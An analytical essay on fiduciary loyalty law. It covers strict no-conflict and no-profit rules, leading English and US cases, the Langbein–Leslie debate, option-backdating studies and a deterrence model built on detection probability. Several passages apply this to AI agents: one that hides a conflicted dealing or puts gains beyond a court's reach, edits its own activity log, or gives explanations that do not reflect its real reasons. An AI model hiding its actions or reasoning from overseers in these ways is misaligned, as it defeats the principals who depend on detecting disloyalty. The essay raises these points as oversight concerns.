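# Do strict fiduciary loyalty rules work only where dealings can be seen and courts can undo them?

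## What are strict loyalty rules, and why do they ignore motive?

A fiduciary holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person. Trustees, who hold property for someone else's benefit, are the oldest example, but company directors, solicitors and commercial agents are fiduciaries too. The person a fiduciary acts for is the principal, or the beneficiary if the fiduciary is a trustee. The loyalty rules come from equity, a body of principles that the English Court of Chancery developed alongside the common law and that courts across the common-law world still apply.

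The duty of loyalty distinguishes a fiduciary from anyone else with a job to do. Lord Justice Millett wrote that a principal is entitled to the fiduciary's "single-minded loyalty", in a passage that *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (Wilde, 2025) calls the classic description. Millett separated loyalty from competence. A faithful servant who does a poor job may have to pay for carelessness, but he has not broken a fiduciary duty.

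Two rules put the duty into practice. The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from acting where personal interest and duty may conflict. The no-profit rule requires a fiduciary to hand over any profit made from the position. Neither rule applies if the principal gives informed consent, meaning agreement after learning everything relevant. The principal must have agreed that the fiduciary may keep a profit, not merely have known about it.

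These loyalty rules are strict because they forbid or reverse conflicted conduct regardless of motive or harm. Lawyers also call them prophylactic, because they guard against disloyalty without requiring proof of it. Wilde illustrates the no-conflict rule with a Victorian case, *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie Brothers*, in which a railway company had agreed to buy iron chairs from a firm. The chairman of the railway's directors was also a partner in the firm, so his duty to seek the lowest price for the railway conflicted with his interest in the firm getting the highest. The House of Lords refused to let the firm enforce the contract.

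A principal whose fiduciary breaks these rules has several remedies. Rescission cancels a transaction and returns both sides to where they were before it. Disgorgement requires the fiduciary to hand over the gain from a breach, whatever the principal lost. English courts order this through an account of profits. A constructive trust makes the gain the principal's property from the moment the fiduciary receives it, so the principal can claim the asset itself, not just its value. A principal who suffered a loss can ask for compensation instead.

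### A sale to a hidden buyer

Suppose a trustee holds land worth £1.2 million and sells it for £1.0 million to a company he secretly owns. The company gains £200,000, and the trust loses the same amount. Lawyers would call this a conflicted transaction, meaning a dealing within the fiduciary's role in which the fiduciary also has a personal interest.

Under the no-conflict rule, the beneficiary can have the sale cancelled by showing that the trustee sold the land to a company in which he had an interest, unless he can show that she gave informed consent. The trust then gets the land back and returns the £1.0 million to the company. She doesn't have to prove bad faith. If she did, the trustee could argue that the market looked weak, that the valuation was too high, or that no one else had made a firm offer. Under the rule, these arguments don't matter even if they are true.

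In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), Lord Leggatt said that a principal can have a transaction set aside if the other party knew of the fiduciary's conflict. The principal need not show that the conflict affected anyone's conduct or judgment, which he thought would often be impossible to determine. In the land sale, the company clearly knew of the conflict, because the trustee owns the company. The beneficiary could cancel the sale even if the company had paid the full £1.2 million.

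The UK Supreme Court considered a similar, real sale in *Stevens (Respondent) v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (2025). In 2005 a company sold three hotels to a buyer that appeared to belong to a Mr Stevens. Both Stevens and the buyer were fronts for Mr Ruhan, one of the company's directors. The company received the market price and lost nothing at that stage. Between 2006 and 2008 the buyer resold the hotels, which by then had planning permission for housing, and more than £100 million of the profit went to Ruhan, who spent it. Both sides accepted that the company would never have developed the sites itself. Even so, the profits had belonged to the company in equity from the moment Ruhan received them, and a majority of the court held Stevens liable to compensate it for helping to dissipate them. Lord Burrows dissented on Stevens's liability because he thought the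 scheme as a whole had caused the company no loss.

### Where the strictness comes from

Lawyers usually trace the strict approach to *Keech v Sandford*, a Chancery case of 1726. A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a child could not make a binding promise to pay the rent. Landlords could normally seize a tenant's goods for unpaid rent, but a lease of profits alone left nothing to seize, so this landlord would have had to rely on the promise. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

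The trustee had a good defence, since there was clear proof of the refusal and the child had lost nothing that he could otherwise have had. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, said that he was not alleging fraud, but he still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits made since the renewal. He also protected the trustee from the obligations under the lease. He conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could take leases for themselves after a refusal, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

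Lord King did not state the mechanism. On Lord Leggatt's reading, a trustee who stands to gain from a landlord's refusal may engineer one or try less hard to avoid it. The reasoning is therefore mostly about other trustees. The next case might have the same proof of refusal, and a court could not reliably tell whether the landlord had made up his own mind or the trustee had quietly encouraged him.

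The House of Lords applied this rule very strictly in two twentieth-century cases. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*, directors wanted their company to lease two cinemas through a subsidiary that needed £5,000 of capital. They concluded that the company could find only £2,000, so they invested their own money, and they later had to give up the profit on their shares. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a family trust's solicitor learned through his work for the trust that a company in which the trust held shares was worth far more than its share price. He and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the remaining shares and made money for themselves and for the trust. They had acted honestly, and the trust had neither the power nor the money to buy the shares itself, but the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, for their profits less a generous allowance for their work.

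Critics have long thought these results too harsh. Lord Leggatt gave the criticism some weight. He found it hard to see how a principal benefits from a rule that discourages an honest fiduciary from risking his own money to earn the principal a profit the principal could not otherwise have made.

### The rule in English law today

The court had a chance to soften the rule in *Rukhadze*, though the facts were much less sympathetic. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very rich Georgian businessman, died in February 2008 and left assets in secretive arrangements around the world. A firm called Salford began tracing and defending them for his family while it negotiated a contract that promised a large reward. Irakli Rukhadze, a director of Salford until the end of 2009, and two colleagues who also owed fiduciary duties decided to take the work for themselves. While still in their posts, they disparaged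 Salford and its owner to the family. They left in May 2011, signed their own contract with the family in October 2012 and received their money in 2018. Salford's successors sued. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Cockerill, put the net profit at $179 million, let the three men keep a quarter of it for their skill and effort, and ordered them to pay about $134 million plus interest.

The men appealed on causation, arguing that a fiduciary should hand over only the profit he would not have made "but for" the breach. They said they owed nothing, because they would have won the same contract if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal. Alternatively, they said they owed half, because the trial judge had found that without any breach the parties would most likely have agreed to split the profits equally. Seven justices sat instead of the usual five because allowing the appeal would have meant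 departing from *Regal* and *Boardman*. All seven dismissed the appeal.

Lord Briggs, writing for a majority of four, held that both rules exist to deter people who have promised single-minded loyalty from giving in to temptation, and that no one had suggested people were now less prone to it. He treated the payment of profits as a duty in its own right, which arises when the money comes in, rather than only as a remedy for some other wrong. He reasoned that a "but for" defence would turn a simple instruction to avoid conflicts unless the principal consents into permission to enter them and argue afterwards. It would also discourage principals from suing, since the dispute would depend on hypothetical events about which the fiduciary usually knows more than they do. He considered the allowance for work and skill a better safety valve, partly because a fiduciary tempted to stray should see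 losing the profit as virtually certain and receiving the allowance as only possible.

The other three justices reached the same result by different routes. Lord Leggatt thought the phrase "profit rule" misleading because the wrong lies in using the principal's property, information or opportunities for oneself, not in making a profit. He accepted a "but for" test and held that the men failed it, because they would have made none of the money if they had not exploited the opportunity. In his view, it was irrelevant whether the principal would have agreed if asked.

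Lord Burrows saw the account of profits as a remedy for a wrong, but thought it would lose its point if a fiduciary could reply that he could have made the same profit lawfully. He also pointed out that a fiduciary with something to gain may deceive himself into sincerely believing that he is acting honestly. A test of good faith would not catch such a person. Lady Rose had more sympathy with the men's complaint. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of her judgment, they complained that their formal roles had been chosen for tax and similar reasons and did not reflect how they really did business. But she thought any change was a matter for Parliament, which had codified directors' duties in 2006 without relaxing them.

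Wilde argues that the court dealt with the weaker of two points. He thinks it is easy to reject a fiduciary's claim that he could have made the profit lawfully, but that the finding that these men probably would have agreed a half share deserved separate treatment. In his view, taking the other half, some $90 million, would have been enough of a deterrent. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the case in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, argues instead that the outcome was obvious and that strictness pushes fiduciaries, who often know far more than their principals, to disclose and ask for consent. The note's argument is more convincing, because under Wilde's approach a fiduciary who said nothing and was caught would keep roughly the share he could have had by asking, and so would lose little by staying silent.

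### The argument from discovery and reversal

All of this reasoning concerns a fiduciary whose profit has come to light. In law the duty to pay arises at once and without any demand. In practice, a fiduciary who means to keep the money will pay only after someone has found out and a court has made an effective order. That gap is the starting point for an argument about the limits of strict loyalty rules:

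1. Motive is hard to prove. A court can seldom tell whether a conflict swayed a fiduciary, and the fiduciary may not know either. (The cases rest at least as much on deterring temptation, and Lord Briggs denied that difficulties of proof explain why equity rejects the "but for" defence.)
2. A strict loyalty rule therefore attaches to an outward event, such as a sale in which the trustee has an interest or a profit made from the position.
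3. Someone must be able to discover that event. A beneficiary who never learns who owns the buying company will not ask a court to cancel the sale. A trustee's duty to keep records helps only if the records reveal the owner, and the threat of liability weakens as discovery becomes less likely.
4. A court must be able to impose the consequence. The land must still be there to return, or the gain must be within reach; rescission in particular is unavailable once the two sides cannot go back to where they were.
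5. An agent, whether a person or an AI system, that can hide the event or put its results beyond a court's reach therefore escapes the rule, however strict the rule may be.

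## What must be visible for a strict rule to catch a breach?

Under a strict loyalty rule, a beneficiary doesn't have to prove why her trustee acted, but she does have to prove what he did. Five kinds of fact matter, though not every claim needs all of them:

- The transaction itself. She has to know that the trust sold, bought or lent something, or that the trustee received a payment.
- Its date and terms. The date shows whether the trustee was still in office and whether any consent came first, and it may decide whether she is too late to sue. The terms show what each side would have to give back.
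- The person behind the other party. A sale to a company looks like an ordinary sale until someone connects the company to the trustee.
- The link to the trustee's role. Fiduciaries may make money in their own affairs, so she has to show that this profit came out of the position.
- The destination of the gain. A court needs to know roughly what the trustee made before it can order him to hand it over, and a claim to the asset itself requires someone to trace it.

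A trustee who claims consent must prove it. He may also be able to rely on the trust deed, because the person who sets up a trust can authorise some conflicts in advance.

In the trustee's sale of land to his own company, the beneficiary can learn most of the facts fairly easily. Proper accounts will show the sale, its date and its price, because the land has left the trust and £1.0 million has come in. The trustee signed the papers as trustee, which connects the sale to his role. The £200,000 gain is still part of the land's value, so nobody has to trace it until the company sells.

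The trustee only has to hide his ownership of the company. If the beneficiary doesn't know about it, she sees a sale to a stranger at a disappointing price. Her best claim is then that the trustee was careless, and she would need valuation evidence to prove it.

Mr Ruhan hid the same fact when his company sold three hotels, in a case that later reached the UK Supreme Court. The company knew the date and price of the sale, but not that he was behind the buyer. Because the buyer paid the market price, nothing about the price was suspicious.

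A strict rule is still harder for a trustee to evade than a rule about motive. He can easily keep his reasons to himself, and nobody else can check them. To hide his ownership of a company, he needs a nominee (someone who holds the shares in his place) or a chain of other companies, and either one leaves documents and involves people who know the truth. The strict rule therefore depends on a fact that outsiders can sometimes observe, instead of one that almost nobody can. How much this helps depends on how well the trustee hides his ownership.

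Secret profits are often harder to find than self-interested sales because the principal's books may not record them. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2014, a group of investors paid €211.5 million for a company that owned a Monte Carlo hotel. The firm negotiating for them had agreed to take a €10 million commission from the seller. The investors knew the price and the seller's identity, but they did not know about the commission, and no record of it had to reach them.

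### Inferring disloyalty from its appearance

In *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991), an influential economic account of these rules, Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman describe a principal who hands control of an asset to a fiduciary. He can then wrong her by appropriating some of the asset's value or by managing it carelessly. Both wrongs are hard to prove, because she sees little of what he does and results depend partly on luck.

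Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, gives the example of an estate agent who cannot find a buyer at the owner's price. The owner can seldom tell whether the agent made too little effort, the price was too high, or the market fell. Economists call this problem hidden action, and it makes a bad result weak evidence against the agent.

Cooter and Freedman argue that the law infers disloyalty from the appearance of appropriation. A sale by a trustee to his own company looks like appropriation, so a court treats it as disloyal without checking whether he took anything. Carelessness has no equally reliable outward sign, so courts compare what the fiduciary did with what a prudent person would have done. The inference of disloyalty will sometimes be wrong about a particular trustee, but it is acceptable as a general policy if most conflicted dealings are dangerous and an honest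 trustee can avoid them, or ask for consent, with little trouble or expense.

This account supports the claim that strict rules depend on observation, because a court cannot infer anything from an appearance of conflict that nobody has noticed. It also suggests a bias in detection, because honest fiduciaries have less reason to hide their conflicts, so the conflicts that come to light easily will include many of the harmless ones. A trustee who plans to take value from the trust has a strong reason to make the buyer look like a stranger.

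### Making the fiduciary produce the evidence

Fiduciary law helps the principal find out what the fiduciary has done. Sitkoff describes its basic method as letting the fiduciary act freely and then inviting the principal to examine whether the action was in her interests. Trust law supports this review with more specific duties. A trustee must keep adequate records, label trust property as belonging to the trust, and keep it separate from his own. He must also tell the beneficiaries in advance about significant or non-routine transactions.

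Each duty helps establish a different fact that a claimant may need. Records show that a transaction happened, when, and on what terms. Labelling and separation make an asset easier to follow, since trust money in a trustee's personal account soon becomes hard to distinguish from his own. Advance notice lets the beneficiary ask who the buyer is while she can still object. English trustees have similar duties to keep accounts, provide information and let beneficiaries inspect documents, according to i-law's *Trustees’ duty to provide information to beneficiaries*.

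American trust law has moved towards requiring trustees to volunteer information. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law as it stood in the 1950s, ordinarily required a trustee to give information only when a beneficiary asked for it. But a trustee who dealt with the beneficiary on his own account had to reveal all the material facts. The Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute for the states, requires trustees to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed without waiting for a request. According to its official comment, this may include advance notice of sales of land and other assets that are hard to value or replace.

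Sitkoff argues that disgorgement also encourages openness, because a fiduciary who cannot keep a gain has a reason to reveal the opportunity and negotiate with the principal over how to share it. For a "cunning fiduciary" who reckons that the principal may never discover the profit, he looks to punitive damages, extra sums that punish the wrongdoer. He thereby concedes that the incentive to disclose is weak for someone who expects to hide the gain. Punitive damages also require a claimant who has found out about it.

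The deeper problem with these duties is that the fiduciary writes the records. In the land sale, the trustee's accounts could correctly give the price, the date and the buying company's name without showing the beneficiary who owned the company. The trustee has a duty to tell her, but a trustee willing to sell trust land to himself will probably also be willing to withhold that.

The duties still give a beneficiary somewhere to start investigating, and a trustee who wants to deceive her has to keep more documents consistent. A court may also draw conclusions against a trustee whose records are missing. But the best evidence of who owned the company will usually come from someone the trustee doesn't control, such as a bank or a public registry. The UK, for example, has required overseas companies that own British land to register their beneficial owners since 2022. Similarly, the activity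 log of an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user with little supervision) is better evidence if the agent cannot edit it or choose what goes into it.

### Was strictness a remedy for weak courts?

The Yale legal historian John Langbein argues in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) that trust law's strict rule on conflicted transactions, known in America as the "no further inquiry" rule, made sense when courts were bad at finding facts but makes much less sense now.

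Judges once defended the rule by arguing that trustees could hide what they did. Lord Hardwicke worried in 1747 that a trustee who dealt with himself could conceal fraud. Lord Eldon said in 1803 that no court could find out the truth in most such cases. In the New York case of *Davoue v. Fanning* (1816), the leading early American decision, Chancellor Kent also worried that a beneficiary might be unable to prove fraud.

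Eldon had good reason to despair of his own court. In most circumstances, Chancery judges could consider only the parties' pleadings and written answers to questions that lawyers had drafted without knowing what the witnesses would say. Lawyers could question a witness only once, so nobody could follow up a surprising answer. Witnesses did not give evidence in open court, so judges could not watch them under cross-examination. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, and he had many other duties. Langbein calls the strict rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless Chancery case.

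In his view, three changes have removed most of the old justification. Courts that enforce trusts can now order the parties to produce documents and can hear witnesses under cross-examination. Trustees keep far better records, especially banks, where account officers, accountants and committees have to document decisions to work together. Trustees must also disclose more than they once did. The English Court of Appeal expressed some of the same doubt in *Holder v Holder* in the late 1960s, observing that modern judges decide questions about people's knowledge and intentions almost every day.

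Langbein would keep the presumption against a conflicted transaction but let the trustee rebut it by proving that he had acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. In the land sale, a trustee who sold £200,000 below value would almost certainly fail. A trustee who paid the full £1.2 million after advertising the land widely might succeed, but under the strict rule the beneficiary could cancel that sale too.

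His best example of the harm the present rule can do is *In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case of 1946. Executors had to sell a commercial property to pay estate taxes, and an investor named Cohen offered more than its appraised value. One executor, Ely, thought Woolworth might pay even more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the property himself at Cohen's price if both buyers fell through. Both did, so Ely had to buy it. Years later, some of the beneficiaries persuaded the court to cancel the sale. The judge did not doubt that the price was fair and that everyone had acted in good faith, but he feared that a less reputable executor would copy the arrangement.

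Ely had told his co-executors everything. Langbein uses three decided cases, including *Boardman v Phipps*, to show the rule's harshness, and he notes that in all three the fiduciaries had disclosed the material facts in advance to fellow trustees or beneficiaries. As Cooter and Freedman's account would lead one to expect, a strict rule can be harshest on people who make their conflicts easy to see.

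Langbein also objects to the old argument's logic, finding it odd that courts should refuse to examine an openly conflicted deal because some other trustee might have hidden his misconduct. The objection has force in *Kilmer*, but a judge cannot always tell whether all the relevant facts have been disclosed. Langbein himself imagines a trustee who buys trust land because he alone knows there is oil under it. The beneficiary knows who bought the land and at what price, but doesn't know about the oil, which is what made the deal unfair. Langbein answers that the trustee would have to prove he had no such knowledge, and that the constant risk of liability would make him hesitate to buy.

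He accepts that modern records have limits. Routine record-keeping will not catch every irregularity, and amateur trustees, often friends or relatives of the family, have improved less than professionals. Both are substantial exceptions. Routine accounts may miss an undisclosed interest in a buyer, for example.

Melanie Leslie, a law professor at Cardozo, wrote a full reply to Langbein, *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005). In a companion article, *Trusting Trustees* (2005), she argues that Langbein's test would destroy the duty of loyalty as a moral norm and so increase opportunism by trustees, at least at the margins. She thinks fiduciary duties work best when people see them as moral obligations as well as legal rules. In her view, if courts remove the stigma from profiting out of a trust, trustees will test how far they can go.

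Leslie also argues that company law's looser approach does not suit trusts. Shareholders can sell their shares if they distrust the directors, and the share price may fall when managers behave badly. Trust beneficiaries usually have no market for their interests, and Leslie concludes that market forces do not significantly constrain trustees. Without a share price to reveal a problem, beneficiaries rely more on what trustees tell them and on what a court can find out later.

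American lawmakers were already relaxing the rule before Langbein's article appeared. The Uniform Trust Code of 2000 removed the "no further inquiry" rule for one category of previously forbidden dealings. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* quotes it, goes further for agents who manage someone else's affairs under a power of attorney. An agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable solely because he also benefits.

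The choice of agents is surprising if visibility is the main consideration. Families often use these powers after the principal has lost the capacity to manage her own affairs, when she cannot watch the agent. The case for the Act is that the agent is usually a spouse or child who will inherit anyway, so a ban on every conflict would disqualify the people most likely to care about her. When Langbein wrote, the draft Act let relatives and other interested people ask a court to review the agent's conduct, so others could watch the agent for her.

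Neither side has a solution for a trustee who hides his ownership of the buying company. Langbein would let a trustee defend a conflicted sale and Leslie would not, but both assume that a beneficiary has found the conflict. The strict rule helps most when a beneficiary can see the conflict but can't judge the merits of the sale. For example, she may know that the trustee owned the buyer, yet have no way to learn what he knew about the land or whether he discouraged other bidders.

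Langbein's argument therefore supports a strict rule again when an agent is harder to investigate. His confidence depends on courts being able to question witnesses and on institutions where many people record and review each decision. When an AI agent finds a supplier, negotiates and pays within a few minutes, there may be no colleague who could have noticed something odd. The agent's explanation for choosing that supplier may not describe what actually led to the choice. If a court cannot reliably examine the merits, its position is closer to Lord Eldon's, and a rule that avoids the question becomes attractive again.

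Leslie's arguments apply less evenly to AI agents. An agent may not respond to stigma as a professional trustee does, so the moral norm may have little effect on the agent itself, though it could still influence the people who build and sell it. Her concern about principals who know much less than their fiduciaries applies more strongly. But a strict rule would help a user only after someone discovered, for instance, that the agent's provider owned the supplier.

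### A false date on a stock option

Stock-option backdating in the United States shows what can happen when a fiduciary hides just one of the facts needed to catch a breach, in this case the grant date. An option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board grants options when the shares trade at $30 but records the grant as made three weeks earlier, when they traded at $20. The executive starts with a gain of $10 a share, or $1 million on 100,000 options, but the paperwork shows an ordinary option with no built-in gain.

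The company would eventually publish the recipient, the number of options, the price and a false date. An investor reading any single filing had no obvious way to know that the date was false.

Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, found the evidence in share prices. In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), he examined 5,977 option awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and compared each company's share returns around the award date with its expected returns. For awards that did not follow a fixed annual schedule, returns were abnormally low before the recorded date and abnormally high after it, and the pattern grew stronger over the years.

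This pattern does not prove that anyone changed a date. An executive who knows that good news is coming might arrange to receive options just before the announcement, which is a different abuse. Lie therefore looked separately at the part of each return that movements in the whole market would predict. That part was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. Executives can hardly forecast the stock market, so Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates retroactively.

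A change in reporting rules then allowed a better test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could report an option grant as late as 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. For a grant early in the year, this left more than twelve months to look back for a low price. From that date, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required them to report within two business days.

In *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (2007), Randall Heron and Lie compared grants made before and after the two-day reporting limit. Faster reporting should have made little difference to the price pattern if executives had been timing real grants around company news, but it should have removed most of the benefit if they had been choosing dates with hindsight. The pattern became much weaker after the limit. It disappeared for grants reported within one day, remained for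 those reported later, and tended to grow with the delay. Heron and Lie attributed most of the original pattern to backdating.

A follow-up, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), used grants from 1996 to 2005 to estimate the size of the change. Without manipulation, returns after a grant should be higher than returns before it about as often as they are lower. The paper used the excess of grants followed by higher returns to estimate how many dates had been manipulated. For unscheduled grants at the market price, the estimate fell from about 23% before the two-day rule to about 10% afterwards.

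These comparisons are strong evidence that visibility matters, because backdating was just as improper before August 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley brought other reforms at the same time, and the accounting scandals of that period may have made executives more cautious, but neither explains why the pattern depends so closely on the reporting delay. Executives did not report late at random, which also supports the explanation, because someone who picks a date from two weeks ago cannot report the grant within two days of that date. Executives could still backdate under the new deadline, but they had to file late, and anyone could see that they had.

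The episode also gives reason to doubt Langbein's confidence in records. Public companies had boards, auditors and legal duties to disclose, yet many of them recorded false dates for years, and the extra paperwork repeated those dates. Lie could detect the pattern because executives could not alter the market's share prices. The two-day rule worked because it put the grant date on record with an outsider before executives could benefit much from hindsight. Lie's statistics could not show which individual grants had false dates, but they gave journalists, regulators and shareholders a reason to look at particular companies.

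*Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), one of the resulting lawsuits, shows why backdating is disloyal. A shareholder of the chip maker Maxim Integrated Products sued over nine option grants to its chief executive, John Gifford, between 1998 and 2002. The shareholders had approved plans that barred option prices below the market price on the grant date. The complaint relied on an analysis by the bank Merrill Lynch, which found that Maxim's shares returned an annualised 243% soon after grants to management, compared with an annualised market return on the shares of 29%.

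Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the whole case. He was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, so he made no finding that backdating had happened. He reasoned that directors act in bad faith when they deliberately break a plan approved by shareholders and then publish false statements to make it look as if they followed it. Under Delaware law, acting in bad faith breaches a director's duty of loyalty.

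This reasoning depends on bad faith, and so on the directors' state of mind, which a strict loyalty rule would not examine. But discovering the backdating was harder than proving intent, because once the dates looked false, a run of grants at unusually low prices was hard to explain innocently. This is some evidence against the view that proving motive is always the main obstacle.

Maxim's directors also argued that the shareholder had sued too late. Chandler rejected the argument because the alleged false filings would have kept investors from discovering the truth. But he dismissed the claims over grants made before April 2001, when the plaintiff first owned Maxim shares. The plaintiff had no right to sue over those grants, even though evidence about their dates had come to light.

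## How likely must detection be for the threat of liability to deter?

As the Maxim case showed, discovery is only one of several steps that must succeed before a disloyal fiduciary pays anything. The odds that all of them succeed matter because fiduciary law relies mainly on the threat of liability to keep fiduciaries loyal.

Sitkoff calls deterrence the "functional core" of fiduciary duty. A fiduciary acts in the principal's interests because he expects to be held liable afterwards if he does not. *Corporate Control Transactions* (1982), by the American law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, compares this approach with the law on bank robbery. The state punishes bank robbers, but it does not search every bank customer. Searches would greatly inconvenience the honest majority, as would requiring a beneficiary to approve everything her trustee does.

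Sitkoff explains that the alternatives to liability after the fact have their own weaknesses. A principal can't write instructions for every situation, and she often hires an agent because she lacks the skill to check his work. Paying him by results helps only partly. An estate agent on a 5% commission earns an extra $50 if he raises the price of a house by $1,000. If getting the higher price would take $100 of extra effort, he won't do it, although an owner selling the house herself would.

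Courts do not let the parties remove liability altogether. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excused a trustee from liability for losses unless he had committed actual fraud. But Lord Justice Millett said that some core obligations must remain: "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts." The Delaware Supreme Court took the same view in *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002) and reviewed the trustees' decisions despite a clause in the trust deed barring any court from doing so. It reasoned that someone who holds property with no binding duty to anyone else is close to owning it outright.

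These judgments concern rights that exist in law whether or not anyone uses them. If a trustee sells the trust's land to a company he owns and the beneficiary never finds out, she still has the right to cancel the sale, and the trust is still a trust. But the trustee may have very little to fear if she doesn't know she can use that right.

### When does disloyalty pay?

Suppose a disloyal trustee gains an amount G. Let p be the probability of effective enforcement, meaning the chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and actually collects the money. Let S be the total that the trustee then has to pay, including the return of his gain. He receives G for certain and pays pS on average, so the breach does not pay when:

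pS ≥ G, or equivalently S ≥ G/p

Disgorgement alone sets S equal to G, so the trustee's expected profit is G − pG, or (1 − p)G, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Cooter and Freedman compared the trustee to a thief who only has to return the stolen goods if caught, and so loses nothing by trying.

In the land sale, G is £200,000. If p is 0.3, disgorgement leaves the fiduciary with an expected profit of £140,000. To remove that profit, a court would have to make him pay about £667,000 in total, more than three times what he gained.

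| Probability of effective enforcement (p) | Expected profit if he only hands over his gain | Total payment needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £200,000 |
| 0.5 | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| 0.3 | £140,000 | £667,000 |
| 0.1 | £180,000 | £2,000,000 |
| 0.05 | £190,000 | £4,000,000 |

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders respond to both the chance and the size of a penalty, so a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied this to civil claims, arguing that courts should set damages at the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer will be found liable. Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, extends their formula to trustees and to gains as well as harm.

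Gains need separate treatment because a trustee can profit by more than the beneficiary loses. In one of Kelly's examples, a trustee leases trust property to himself, gains $120 and costs the beneficiary $100. If he only had to compensate her, he would come out $20 ahead even if a court held him liable every time. Disgorgement removes the $20. But if his chance of paying is only 20%, a court would have to take $600, five times his gain, to deter him. Kelly calls the extra $480 "punitive disgorgement" and would let the beneficiary choose between a multiple of her loss and a multiple of his gain. The difference would have mattered in Mr Ruhan's hotel sale, where the company sold at the market price and lost nothing, so a multiple of its loss would have been zero.

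Suppose the beneficiary has a 50% chance of discovering who owns the buying company, an 80% chance of suing and winning if she does, and a 75% chance of collecting the money if she wins. Then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. If she also had to prove bad faith, her chance of suing and winning might fall to 40%, which would halve p to 0.15. The payment needed to deter the trustee would then double to about £1.3 million.

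A strict loyalty rule therefore partly substitutes for a larger penalty, which is how Easterbrook and Fischel read Cooter and Freedman's theory. By treating the appearance of disloyalty as a wrong, courts make liability more likely and need a smaller multiplier. But the strict rule mainly raises the chance that a beneficiary who discovers the sale will sue and win. Even if every such beneficiary did, p could not rise above 0.375 in this example, because half of beneficiaries would never discover the sale and a quarter of the winners would never collect.

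The condition assumes that the trustee is risk neutral, meaning that a 30% chance of losing £667,000 troubles him as much as a certain loss of £200,000. A smaller threat would deter a cautious trustee, while one already facing bankruptcy might need a larger threat because he has little left to lose. The condition also leaves out conscience and assumes that the agent responds to the prospect of losing money, which an AI system may not do.

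It also leaves out every penalty except the payment itself. A disloyal trustee may lose his post, his fees and his reputation, and in England he can go to prison for up to ten years if he dishonestly abuses his position. Suppose these other penalties are worth L to him and apply only when he has to pay. The condition becomes p(S + L) ≥ G. If p is 0.3 and he has to pay only disgorgement, L would have to be about £467,000. A solicitor with a long career ahead of him might easily have that much at stake, but a family friend who acts as trustee once may not.

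Finally, the trustee acts on his own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low, and he can lower p itself by hiding the sale more carefully. A heavier penalty gives him more reason to do so. If tripling the payment leads him to hire a better nominee, some of the extra deterrence disappears.

### How often does wrongdoing come to light?

No one has measured the probability of detection, p, for trusts. Kelly found no reliable data on how often trustees escape liability, so the best evidence comes from fraud in public companies, where researchers have more data. Even there, undetected fraud doesn't appear in any dataset.

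*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2023) gets around this problem by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, when a scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed the firm's reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also searching those companies for similar frauds.

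The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds had started before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, it could not have deterred them and could only have made them easier to find.

The method assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. In a made-up example, if investigators then found fraud at 6% of those clients and 2% of the other companies, the true rate at the other companies would also be 6%, so ordinary scrutiny would have found only a third of the fraud there.

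The actual ratio depended on what the researchers counted:

- 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors helped to reveal
- 0.34 for restatements, in which companies corrected their accounts for more than clerical errors
- 0.47 for securities fraud claims that shareholders brought as class actions
- 0.52 for accounting enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator

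Their best estimate of the probability of detection is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the auditor-revealed frauds with the restatements, because new auditors were most likely to catch those. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, most of it undetected.

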